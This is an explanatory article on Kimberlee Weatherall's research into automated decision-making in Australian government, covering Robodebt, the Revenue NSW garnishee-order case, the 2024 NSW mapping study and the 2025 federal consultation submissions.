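# Kimberlee Weatherall on automated decision-making in government after Robodebt

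## Robodebt and what the Royal Commission recommended

Kimberlee Weatherall is a law professor at the University of Sydney who works on how the law should treat new technology. Weatherall is also a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre. Weatherall sat on the federal government's AI Expert Group in 2024, according to the biography *Kimberlee Weatherall* on Platform.coop.

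Much of this work concerns automated decision-making (ADM), the use of a computer system to make, or help make, an administrative decision. The usual Australian example is Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme in which the federal government used tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients owed it money. The method was unlawful, and many of the debts did not exist. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme on 7 July 2023. Two of its recommendations, 17.1 and 17.2, deal directly with automation.

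### How the scheme raised a debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's payment depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight gets help for that fortnight, whatever they earned earlier in the year. Tax records are less detailed. Employers tell the tax office how much they paid a worker over a period, and during the Robodebt years that period could be the whole financial year.

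The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, in which Holmes describes the process. The Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, obtained the employer's figure for a recipient's income from the tax office, and a program compared it with the income the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the recipient received a letter with instructions to go online and explain. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the employer's stated period, a step called income averaging. In any fortnight where the averaged amount was more than the recipient could earn before the benefit fell, the system treated the person as overpaid. Human Services then raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. It recovered the money from current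 benefits or through a repayment plan, and it could also use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

An invented example shows how income averaging can produce a false debt. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. They report all of this correctly. The employer's return shows $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 when the person earned nothing. Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. The system then calculates an overpayment of (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = $425 for each fortnight on benefits, and a total debt of 13 × 425 = $5,525, although the person owes nothing. With the 10 per cent penalty, the demand would be $6,077.50.

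If the employer had entered the right dates, the same program would have assigned $2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the fortnights after that, and there would have been no debt. So averaging is reliable only when earnings are level throughout the stated period. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* why level earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

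Human Services used both data-matching and averaging before Robodebt. It reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The department used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases, and a mismatch, previously a reason to investigate, became enough to produce a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

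Disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, though Human Services' own website had told people to keep them for six months, and some employers had since closed. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most people would end up with an averaged debt by default. Even people who logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual income got no warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version.

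### How long it ran, and against what advice

The scheme began as a pilot in April 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notifications a week. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. A minute to ministers in February 2015 passed on the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no legislation was necessary, and did not mention averaging.

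Holmes said the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017, after weeks of press coverage of plainly wrong debts. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft advice that averaging tax-office income to work out a benefit was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced the government to address whether income averaging was lawful. In the first, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly income over exactly the employer's stated period. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the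 court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income data alone. The announcement came about five years after the first written legal warning and fifteen months after the Clayton Utz draft.

The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims". The commission's figure of 381,000 counts people who received refunds, so it excludes anyone whose debt was cancelled before they had paid any of it.

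### Why the existing law did not stop it

Administrative law, which controls how officials use public power, already offered several protections. An official needs legal authority for a decision. People affected by it can often get reasons, though the right depends on the statute. They may also have access to merits review, in which a reviewer considers the matter afresh and can normally substitute a better decision, and to judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), these requirements apply whether a human or a machine decides. Since 2001, social security law had let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, but those programs still had to apply the rule about fortnightly income.

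*Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, by Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, had already used the scheme in 2020 to illustrate how automation bears on transparency, procedural fairness and reviewability. The commission's evidence shows how each of these protections failed.

The requirement of legal authority depended on people inside government taking it seriously, and those who did lost the argument before the scheme started. The debt notices gave no reasons, since they did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. This weakened every later safeguard, because people who could not see that their income had been averaged had little idea what to challenge.

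Merits review worked for the people who reached it. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It also broke its own rules by not referring the decisions to Social Services for a possible appeal. The law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, which made them easier to ignore. Judicial review could end the whole method with one ruling, and eventually it did. But someone had to be willing to go to court, and *Masterton* shows how an agency could try to avoid a ruling by giving up the single debt in dispute.

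Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) observe in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector AI Use* that review tends to look at particular, final decisions and not at the technical system underneath them. This matters a great deal for a rules-based system, which applies fixed instructions. If a misreading of the Act is built into the program, it affects every file the program processes, rather than just some files as it would with an individual officer, and the tribunal corrects the results one at a time.

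Still, the focus on individual cases can't be the whole explanation. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that the Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate administrative practice more broadly, and the Ombudsman did investigate Robodebt. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of its legal advice, and the Ombudsman's report of April 2017 accepted that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Ministers then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and thought that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

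Robodebt was partly a scandal about honesty in government, since clerks could have done the same unlawful averaging by hand. But automation made it possible on a far larger scale. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken about 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

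### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations. In 17.1 the commission proposed that the Commonwealth, meaning the federal government, "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It attached three conditions for any use of ADM:

- People affected by a decision should have a clear path to seek review.
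- Departmental websites should tell people that the department uses ADM, and explain in plain language how the process works.
- Business rules and algorithms should be available for independent experts to examine.

Business rules are the written instructions that a program carries out. In Robodebt, one of them was to divide the employer's figure evenly over the stated period. The first two conditions mainly help a person who already has a decision to dispute, whereas the third would let an expert compare the rule with the Act without waiting for anyone to appeal. Something close to this happened, late and by accident, when Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published a legal critique of averaging and a tribunal member relied on it in a 2018 ruling. The article and the ruling prompted Social Services to seek the Clayton Utz advice.

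In recommendation 17.2, the commission said the Commonwealth "should consider" setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover a system's technical side and its effects on people, in particular fairness, the avoidance of bias and usability for clients. The list doesn't include lawfulness, which is odd because an unlawful calculation was at the centre of Robodebt. The commission also didn't propose that the body should be able to stop a system, or that a system should have to pass a check before use.

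Both recommendations use the words "should consider", so a government could comply with either by considering the change and rejecting it. The three conditions in 17.1 are worded more firmly, but they would not be binding until Parliament or the government turned them into rules. Other recommendations addressed the checks that had failed. The commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-level social security decisions, and it wanted agency heads to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

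The government replied in November 2023. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 56 recommendations plus a "closing observation", a call to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that exempts Cabinet documents. The government rejected that call and accepted all 56 recommendations outright or in principle. It accepted 17.1 and 17.2 outright, but its replies to them promised to "consider opportunities for legislative reform" and to "consider establishing a body". Elsewhere in the response, it went further on legislation, writing that it "has committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework". It made no equivalent commitment to a body, only to "appropriate oversight".

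The government also softened the third condition of 17.1. The commission wanted the business rules and algorithms themselves made available, but the government undertook to consider transparency about how ADM processes operate, for the people affected and "to enable independent scrutiny". An agency could meet that with a general description. The government did point to separate privacy reforms that would give people a right to ask for meaningful information about how certain automated decisions are made. It set no date for either the framework or the body. A year later, the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on the framework and had left the body to follow from it.

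### Weatherall on Robodebt

Statements about Robodebt by Weatherall alone are hard to find in print. Four days after the commission reported, ADM+S held a symposium on the scheme in Sydney. The programme, ADM+S's *After Robodebt* (2023), lists Weatherall as chair of the closing session on lessons and action points. In July 2025, ABC Radio National's *Law Report* broadcast edited highlights of an ADM+S panel with Weatherall, Carney, the University of Sydney researcher Alexandra Sinclair and Kate Allingham, chief executive of the welfare-rights organisation Economic Justice Australia. The episode description, ABC News' *AI and Automated Decision Making in Government* (2025), names the four speakers but doesn't quote them.

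The 2024 submission to the parliamentary committee is the fuller statement. Weatherall led and consolidated it, but it has nine authors, who warn that not all of them necessarily share every view in it. They point out that Robodebt "did not involve AI" and conclude that the law should govern what the government does to people, whatever technology it uses. They give the example of jobseeker profiling, where an older tool used ordinary statistical regression to estimate a person's risk of long-term unemployment and its replacement, as they understand it, uses machine learning for the same purpose. The person being profiled cannot see how either calculation works. A law that applied only to AI would not have covered Robodebt, and it might cover the newer profiling tool but not the older one.

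Weatherall and colleagues agree with the commission's recommendation 17.1 and with the need to clarify the law. They also report that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, was still issuing debt notices that did not explain the calculation. If so, more than a year after the commission's report, the agency had still not learned one of the simplest lessons of the scandal. They want a coordinating body for AI in government that can impose requirements as well as monitor them, which would make it much stronger than the auditor proposed in 17.2.

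Their other concern is automation "upstream" of a decision, where a system sorts people into categories or picks cases for investigation before an official decides anything. Judicial review under the main federal statute generally requires a final or operative decision, and a risk score or a place on a list may not count as one. Robodebt also had such a step. The first letter only asked the recipient to explain a discrepancy, but even people who later proved they owed nothing found the process stressful and slow.

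## The 2024 study of automated systems in New South Wales

Debt collection exposed the legal risk in automation in New South Wales (NSW), as it had with Robodebt. Revenue NSW, the state's tax and debt-recovery agency, can use a garnishee order to make a bank hand over money from the account of someone with unpaid fines. Only courts could once make these orders, but the agency has had the power since 1998. It does not warn the account holder of the order, but it must already have sent at least three notices about the fine.

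### The Revenue NSW case

The NSW Ombudsman investigates complaints about state agencies and councils. Its *Annexure A* (2021) explains how the system worked. One program held information about each person with unpaid fines. A second applied business rules to that information to select people for enforcement. Every night the agency sent the major banks a file naming thousands of people, with an order to take what they owed from any account in their name. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. These figures count orders, not people who lost money, since a bank might hold no account for the person named.

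Some people, including welfare recipients with no other income, found that their balance had dropped to zero. They complained to the Ombudsman about hardship, not automation. "They didn't even know about it," the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Greater transparency needed for Government's use of machine technology in decision-making*. An emptied account looks the same whether an official or a program selected it, so Miller's office also didn't know about the automation until it questioned the agency about its procedures.

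The legal problem was who had made the decision. The Fines Act 1996 gives the power to the Commissioner of Fines Administration, or to a delegate or authorised public servant, who must first be "satisfied" that the Act allows enforcement and then "may" make the order. In the cases the system handled, the Act already required some kind of enforcement, so the discretion was narrow. But someone still had to choose between taking a debt, seizing property and putting a charge on land, and to decide whose debt or which property to pursue. The barristers James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford advised the Ombudsman that between early 2016 and March 2019 no authorised person had gone through the reasoning needed to be satisfied, or had exercised the discretion. The process was therefore unlawful even when the fine was correct and long overdue, whereas Robodebt's averaging could produce a debt that did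 not exist.

Revenue NSW responded to the complaints about hardship by setting a minimum balance that orders had to leave in the account. In September 2018 it also introduced a machine-learning model meant to identify vulnerable people and exclude them. Neither change put an official in charge of the decision. The Ombudsman had also suggested that the agency get expert legal advice on the system, but later learned that the agency had not sought any, even from its own department's lawyers.

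In March 2019 the agency added a human step. A summary report tested a batch of files against criteria drawn from the Act and the business rules, and displayed the results as traffic lights. If every light was green, a staff member approved the orders. Counsel accepted that an authorised person was now formally making the orders, but doubted that this person was really forming the required view or exercising a choice, since it was not enough to approve a batch simply because the lights were green.

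Miller opened a formal investigation in June 2023. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) found that the agency's use of the system for fines was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. It found that the use was "wrong" from March 2019 to March 2022, because the system gave staff no clear and complete basis for a decision and kept no full record of what they decided. Miller did not rule out that some decisions in the second period were lawful. The state's Solicitor General advised that the version introduced in May 2022 complied with the Fines Act.

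### How the researchers looked for other systems

The case prompted the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), a guide to how administrative law applies to automation. Its central point was that an agency cannot hand a statutory function to a machine, although a machine may assist the person who holds that function. Miller admitted in the guide that he did not know how many other agencies were automating such functions, and then commissioned and funded a study to find out. Weatherall led the work at ADM+S with Paul Henman, a researcher on digital government, and six others.

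In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) defined an ADM system as a fully or partly automated technical system that a state or local body uses in administrative decision-making and that affects people. The system might make the final decision, recommend one, guide an official through the steps or gather some of the facts. It need not involve AI, and the decision need not be reviewable by a court. A chatbot could count, since a person can lose an entitlement by following its bad advice. The researchers left out clinical decisions and purely internal business processes.

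The researchers gathered their evidence during 2023. They used a short survey to ask state bodies and councils which systems they were using, had recently stopped using or planned to use within three years, and a longer survey to ask about the design, legal basis and testing of selected systems. They also searched official websites, annual reports and procurement records for 16 terms such as "algorithm" and "decision support", and interviewed public servants for five case studies. The heads of the state's departments had agreed to support the project, but all participation was voluntary, and the Ombudsman did not use any power to compel answers.

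The first survey produced these figures:

| | Surveyed | Replied | Using or planning ADM | Systems reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State departments and agencies | 206 | 77 | 46 | 136 |
| Local councils | 128 | 35 | 14 | 77 |

The researchers then chose 54 of the 213 systems for the longer survey and received answers about 26 of those systems.

### Why the numbers are not a census

The 60 per cent in the first row covers only the 77 state bodies that replied, out of 206 surveyed. The share of all 206 that used or planned ADM could be anywhere from 22 per cent (46/206), if none of the other 129 did, to 85 per cent (175/206), if all of them did. The same calculation for councils gives a range of 11 to 84 per cent. The state also had 11 departments and more than 300 agencies, so the survey left out over a hundred agencies.

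Counting systems is also difficult. The researchers let officials decide what made up one system, and large agencies tended to report a whole platform while small ones listed individual tools. Staff at the births registry disagreed about whether to report their main database or the online registration service that runs on it. Other officials objected to the ADM label and said they had "workflow" or "online registration" systems. Some thought a program was ADM only if it replaced a human.

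The search of public material shows that a survey like this can miss a lot. The researchers found 977 possible systems in that material and rated 530 of them as highly relevant. Only 12 to 18 per cent of the systems in the survey matched anything in the public material. Some of the public references described ideas that agencies had never carried out, so 530 is not a more reliable total than the survey's. But the search suggests that the survey understated councils' use, because the researchers found possible systems at 67 councils, compared with 14 in the survey.

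After the research ended, the Ombudsman sent every department the entries for its portfolio and asked for corrections before publishing them. This time all the departments answered. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) lists 275 systems, 198 in state government and 77 in councils. The office says that 77 systems were new, but the total rose by only 62. Unless the figure of 77 new systems is a mistake, some earlier entries must have been removed, and agencies did report abandoning some planned systems. The list still includes other systems that were only planned, so a headline such as iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* makes it sound more like a count of working tools than it is.

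The study is much better evidence of the range of use. Every portfolio (a group of state bodies working in related areas) reported some use of automated decision-making. About a third of the state systems were still in planning, development or trial.

### From venue bookings to prisons

Weatherall and colleagues' lower-stakes examples include a metropolitan council that used a tool to decide whether someone was eligible to book a venue.

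Online birth registration matters more, because it creates a legal record. A program compares what a parent enters with the information from the hospital or midwife. A small difference in the baby's weight may not matter, but a different date of birth sends the file to an official. In about 70 per cent of cases the details match and the program registers the birth automatically. The law also prohibits obscene or offensive names. That rule is harder to turn into code than a date check, and a journalist was able to register the name "Methamphetamine Rules".

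Corrective Services NSW reported a partly automated decision tree for classifying prisoners and planned to add predictive analytics. Classification mistakes could affect public safety or the prisoner's welfare. The study does not establish how much of the classification is automated.

Most of these systems made little use of AI. The state bodies specified the technology for 99 of their systems. Of those, 45 were structured decision-making tools, which take an official through set questions or steps, and only about 8 per cent used natural language processing, the category that included chatbots and large language models. The system that selects jurors works mainly by random selection and data matching. It draws about 200,000 names from the electoral roll and checks them against other government records. Unlike the Fines Act, the Jury Act expressly allows a computer to make the selection.

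The state's AI Assurance Framework, a set of checks introduced in March 2022, applied only to AI. Most of the listed systems were therefore subject to no rules written for automation, though administrative, privacy and discrimination law still applied to them. The garnishee system of 2016 could have broken the law without using machine learning.

### Lawyers and human decision-makers

Weatherall and colleagues found that 9 of 22 design teams in the longer survey included a legal expert. For systems that contributed to administrative decisions, the figure was 8 of 14. Legal advice before launch was somewhat more common, with respondents reporting internal advice for 11 systems and external advice for two. Some agencies, such as the NSW Architects Registration Board, had both kinds of advice as well as legal expertise on the design team. The NSW Ombudsman later wrote that fewer than half of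 the systems reported to the researchers had any legal input at the design stage. That overstates the evidence, because the researchers had picked the 22 systems for looking legally interesting, and the figure covers only membership of the design team, not every kind of legal advice.

A lawyer who is brought in late can miss an error that is already in the code. Transport for NSW had a system that issued some notices suspending driving licences. Its programmers originally assumed that drivers would promptly reapply for a licence. When drivers didn't, the notice could go out later than the law allowed. The error involved neither AI nor a complicated discretion.

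Most agencies in the longer, smaller survey said that humans still made the decisions. Of the 15 systems that contributed to a decision, one made it alone, and seven, including that one, were at least a main input. Full automation looks less rare in the first survey, where 24 state systems used fully automated rules, which were also the most common technology among councils. Both results can be true, because a rule can run automatically within a process in which an official makes the final decision. But the first survey is a reason not to rely too heavily on the longer survey's reassuring result.

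Even when an official makes the final decision, it may be unlawful if the program shows them inaccurate information or leaves out something the law requires them to consider. A drop-down menu can leave out an option that the statute allows. The official may also come to treat a recommendation as binding, which was the worry about Revenue NSW's green lights. The legal question is whether the official has the right material and actually decides. The researchers did not test how the systems influenced the people using them, so the number of humans in these processes doesn't show whether that happened.

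### Disclosure

When the study appeared in March 2024, NSW agencies had no specific duty to report their use of ADM. Eleven of 25 systems in the longer survey had no general public statement that they existed. Few agencies told individuals that a system had played a part in their case. Respondents for four systems said that commercial confidentiality kept some information from the public. In two cases, a licence-plate recognition system and a Drug Court database, the public body could not inspect the design of the program it had bought, which would make it hard to explain a decision even if the law required it to.

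Weatherall and colleagues recommend that policy-makers decide what to disclose about a system based on its role and its effect on people, whether or not it uses AI. An agency might have to reveal more about a system used for enforcement than about one that only collects data. They see value in a public register with plain descriptions, but would also accept starting with annual reports or existing freedom-of-information rules. Each agency should name a person or team responsible for knowing which systems it runs. They also ask when a new assessment is needed if a supplier adds AI to software an agency already uses, since a feature added in an update may never go through the checks for new purchases.

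They acknowledge that people will not usually search a register before challenging a decision, so having one does not replace telling them how and why the agency made that decision. They add that publishing an entry does not give the public a say before the system goes into use, and that overstretched agencies would have to find the staff to keep entries current.

Weatherall gave evidence to the state Parliament's inquiry into AI on 8 March 2024, the same day Miller sent the study to Parliament. The NSW Ombudsman had also raised the Revenue NSW case with the inquiry in a written submission.

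The NSW Ombudsman agreed with the researchers that voluntary reporting would not produce a complete and lasting picture. Some officials had worried that even naming a system might create a security risk, and some said informally that disclosure could attract scrutiny or calls to stop using it. A voluntary register is most likely to miss these systems. The full response from departments to the later letter suggests that a direct request from an oversight body, with publication to follow, obtains more information than a researcher's survey, but this was a single exercise that did not cover councils. Miller also pointed out that knowing a system exists does not show that it is lawful, and he had seen little sign of external audits or legal reviews.

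Miller's position on informing the people affected had softened slightly. The 2021 guidance said that an agency's reasons to an individual should cover the extent of the automation, the information the system processes and how the technology works. By 2024 Miller accepted that putting this information on a prominent web page could sometimes be enough, though not always, particularly where a decision seriously affects someone's rights or interests.

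In the following month's report on garnishee orders, Miller recommended that Revenue NSW explain on its website what the orders are and how people can challenge them, and that it remind banks not to take protected welfare payments. The NSW Government announced that the agency had committed to carrying out all of the recommendations, none of which required it to tell people that a program had selected them.

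## The 2025 submission to the Attorney-General's Department

In 2023 the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises federal agencies on technology, surveyed them about ADM and gathered information similar to the NSW study's. In October 2024 Weatherall and colleagues told the parliamentary committee that the findings were still not public. The consultation paper that the Attorney-General's Department published the next month included a count of the laws that authorised ADM, but not of the systems that agencies were running.

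### What the Department put forward

The Attorney-General's Department described ADM as the use of technology to automate a decision-making process. Federal statutes commonly call this technology a "computer program". It could be a rules-based system or use machine learning, and it could make all or part of a decision or only assist an official. The Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise ADM, in areas such as migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Parliament had added these provisions piecemeal over many years. Some only permit automation, while others also include safeguards.

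The Department's example of a more complete set of safeguards was the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024, which covers the names that organisations display as the senders of text messages. If the communications regulator arranges for a program to make decisions under the Act, the regulator's chair must announce this on its website and identify the provisions involved. In its *Automated Decision-Making Reform Submission* (2025), ACCAN, the telecommunications consumer body, asked the Department to consider the Act's accountability measures. But such a notice discloses only that a program is in use, so an equivalent notice about Robodebt need not have mentioned income averaging.

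The Department then set out options for each stage of a system's life and asked nine questions about them, without committing itself to any:

| Stage | Options |
|---|---|
| Before use | An assessment of risks, including legal compliance, privacy and human rights |
| While the system runs | Internal and external audits; a duty on whoever controls the system to take reasonable steps to keep it lawful; updates when the law changes |
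| In each decision | Referral of difficult cases to an official; a power to replace a wrong decision; notice that a program played a part; reasons |
| After a decision | Internal review, external merits review, or both |

The Department suggested that agencies could make their use of ADM more transparent by publishing general information about it, reporting statistics on it, or releasing business rules and algorithms. It was most cautious about releasing the rules, because this might give away a supplier's trade secrets or help fraudsters shape a claim. Agencies might be exempt under any of these options for reasons such as national security or commercial value. The Department left the oversight body in recommendation 17.2 for later.

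### The reply from ADM+S

Seven ADM+S researchers responded: José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, Terry Carney, Weatherall, Rita Matulionyte, Julian Thomas, Paul Henman and Veronica Lenard. The centre announced their submission on 10 February 2025. ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025) lists five recommendations:

- The framework should include enforcement and accountability mechanisms.
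- It should include preventive measures that work on whole systems, among them ex ante control (a check that a system must pass before an agency uses it on anyone) and active monitoring.
- An independent body should monitor and enforce standards across government.
- Agencies should adopt "qualified transparency", a term that usually means disclosure whose extent depends on who receives it and on what has to stay confidential.
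- Agencies should build transparency requirements into the way they acquire systems.

The *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* argues that the Department concentrated on legislation and regulation and neglected enforcement, and that a framework has to address systemic issues as well as individual cases. Most of the recommendations depend on the second claim, because a new overseer or a check before launch would be much less necessary if appeals could be trusted to correct a faulty program.

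### Why appeals are not enough

Carney (2026) makes the case at greater length, and alone, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and estimates that about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 cases, reached external merits review. Human Services had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so the estimate required searching the tribunal's debt files by hand for runs of suspiciously level fortnightly earnings. People had to complete an internal review before going to the tribunal, and nobody knows how many gave up after that review.

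Easier appeals would help, but not nearly enough. If a hundred times as many debts had reached the tribunal, and every appeal had succeeded, about 95 per cent of the debts would still have stood. Carney also draws on research into "administrative burden", the time, knowledge and stress involved in dealing with a government program. This burden falls hardest on people with the least money and the least experience of bureaucracy, who are also the most likely to be on benefits.

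One case can do more than cancel one debt, and *Amato* brought down the whole method. In response, Carney imagines a future scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality, for instance one with a blatant factual or mathematical error. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, and without such a point Carney doubts that anything short of a change of government would have stopped it under the old safeguards. The line between factual and legal error isn't quite as clear as this suggests. The court in *Amato* treated a debt without evidence behind it as irrational in law, and a program with serious enough calculation errors might fail on the same ground, though someone would still have to bring the case.

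An agency also has to act on what a case reveals. Carney reports that the Australian bureaucracy suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly after a 2024 tribunal ruling on how officials had assigned income to payment periods. In Britain, by Carney's account, the government faced similar findings about Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, but refused to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much. The tribunal that now handles Australian appeals can refer systemic problems to ministers and department heads. Carney calls this a considerable advance, but it works only if a case reaches the tribunal.

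Individual remedies sometimes do correct a system, but late and with a lot of luck about who appeals and how the agency responds, so the claim that they cannot is slightly too strong. The Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) cites Britain's Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office had unwarranted confidence in its Horizon computer system and the errors took more than two decades to correct.

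The Department had already conceded much of this. It wrote that "considerable harm can occur" before merits review or judicial review can stop unlawful action, and noted that most of its own options would work without anyone having to complain. It was therefore considering more than individual cases. The stronger criticism is that it offered little to deal with an agency that ignored the rules. Its glossary defines the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains a ready-made set of federal powers to inspect and penalise, but the Department made no further use of the Act.

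### Which systems the rules should cover

ADM+S also reported that the seven found the existing approach too narrow because it focused primarily on AI. This is wrong as a description of the Department's paper. The Department wrote that relatively simple rules-based systems deliver most federal ADM and that the framework had to apply appropriately to them.

The complaint is fairer when applied to federal policy as a whole. The Digital Transformation Agency's rules on transparency statements and the government's proposed "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk settings both covered AI but not other automation. The Department repeatedly justified its options as consistent with those guardrails. Someone reading the paper alongside these policies could reasonably worry that the government was shaping its reforms around AI, even though the Department had taken care to include ordinary software.

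The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, wanted a firmer line between ADM and AI. It defined ADM as a process that follows fixed rules without adapting. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper*, it asked for AI to be treated separately to prevent "scope creep". But an agency can replace a fixed formula with machine learning that serves the same purpose, as with the jobseeker profiling that Weatherall and colleagues described in 2024. It would be odd if that change took the program out of the ADM framework altogether.

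A harder disagreement was over risk. The AIIA wanted to leave low-risk uses out of the full framework, and the Department worried about imposing costs on agencies where automation had no direct effect on anyone's rights. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025), the submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, took a middle position. It would apply the framework when automation is material to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and also to administrative actions, such as investigations, that may have a systemic effect on human rights.

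In *Use of automated decision-making by government – consultation paper* (2025), Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, disagreed with narrowing the framework by effect. Anderson argued that an agency might interpret "direct effect" too narrowly, or fail to see how its action affects people outside its own area, and the safeguards would then never apply. Robodebt supports this argument, because its first letter only asked people to explain a discrepancy, which an agency could easily have called low-risk.

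Carney is also sceptical of sorting systems by risk, at least in welfare. The 2026 article argues for attention to harms, because many small harms are easy to overlook individually but add up across a large population. Even a modest cut to a benefit can immediately endanger a household's budget. Still, some threshold seems unavoidable. Few people would want an agency to complete a full audit before automating its mail sorting, and the Department was right that such tools need no special authority from Parliament.

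### Enforcing the rules

Weatherall and colleagues had explained in October 2024 why they thought federal rules were too weak. The government's AI policy of that September was binding on most agencies, but it required them only to appoint accountable officials and publish a transparency statement. Agencies had only to "consider" finding out where they were using AI. Canada, by contrast, made structured risk assessments compulsory. Weatherall and three of her eight co-authors later co-wrote the 2025 submission, which called for the ADM framework itself to include enforcement and accountability.

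The published summaries of that submission do not specify penalties or cover what should happen to people already harmed by a faulty system. Other respondents addressed this harm more concretely. Sacher and Santow proposed a law under which people would not be responsible for errors that an ADM system had materially caused, and agencies would have to tell everyone affected when they found such an error. Anderson wanted agencies to be ready to correct mistakes on the scale they were made, for example by waiving large numbers of debts.

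These proposals would have changed Robodebt more than most of the Department's options for individual decisions. Under Sacher and Santow's rule, a finding that averaging was wrong would have obliged Human Services to contact everyone affected, as well as correct the debt under appeal. The Department considered a duty to think about replacing a decision when an official finds an error. But it noted that most existing ADM laws don't require a replacement, and it wanted to leave agencies some flexibility.

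The AIIA objected to uniform burdens but not to enforcement itself. It supported regular audits and annual reports on error rates and numbers of decisions. It also wanted human oversight to vary with the use and level of risk.

### Checks before and after launch

The Department's main idea for checking systems before launch was a risk assessment, possibly added to the ones agencies already have to do. A check at that stage is attractive because a mistake in the code is easiest to fix before the program has decided anything. ACCAN and the AIIA supported the risk assessment, and the AIIA also wanted compulsory pilot tests for high-risk systems.

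Anderson thought that prescribing a way to assess risk "provides no guarantee of meaningful safeguards" and would work better as a supplement to legislation that makes clear when agencies may not use ADM. Anderson would ban ADM for decisions that call for discretion, because a program tends to apply the same criteria to everyone when the law requires judgement about each case. Sacher and Santow would allow exceptions only in exceptional circumstances justified on human rights grounds.

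Robodebt went ahead despite legal warnings and a pilot, so a form that the same officials filled in and approved would probably have made no difference. This is the argument for control by someone outside the agency, and Sacher and Santow proposed a detailed way to provide it, through a compulsory assurance process based on the NSW Government's AI Assessment Framework. Unlike a risk assessment, this process would allow an independent committee to review systems and refuse to approve them.

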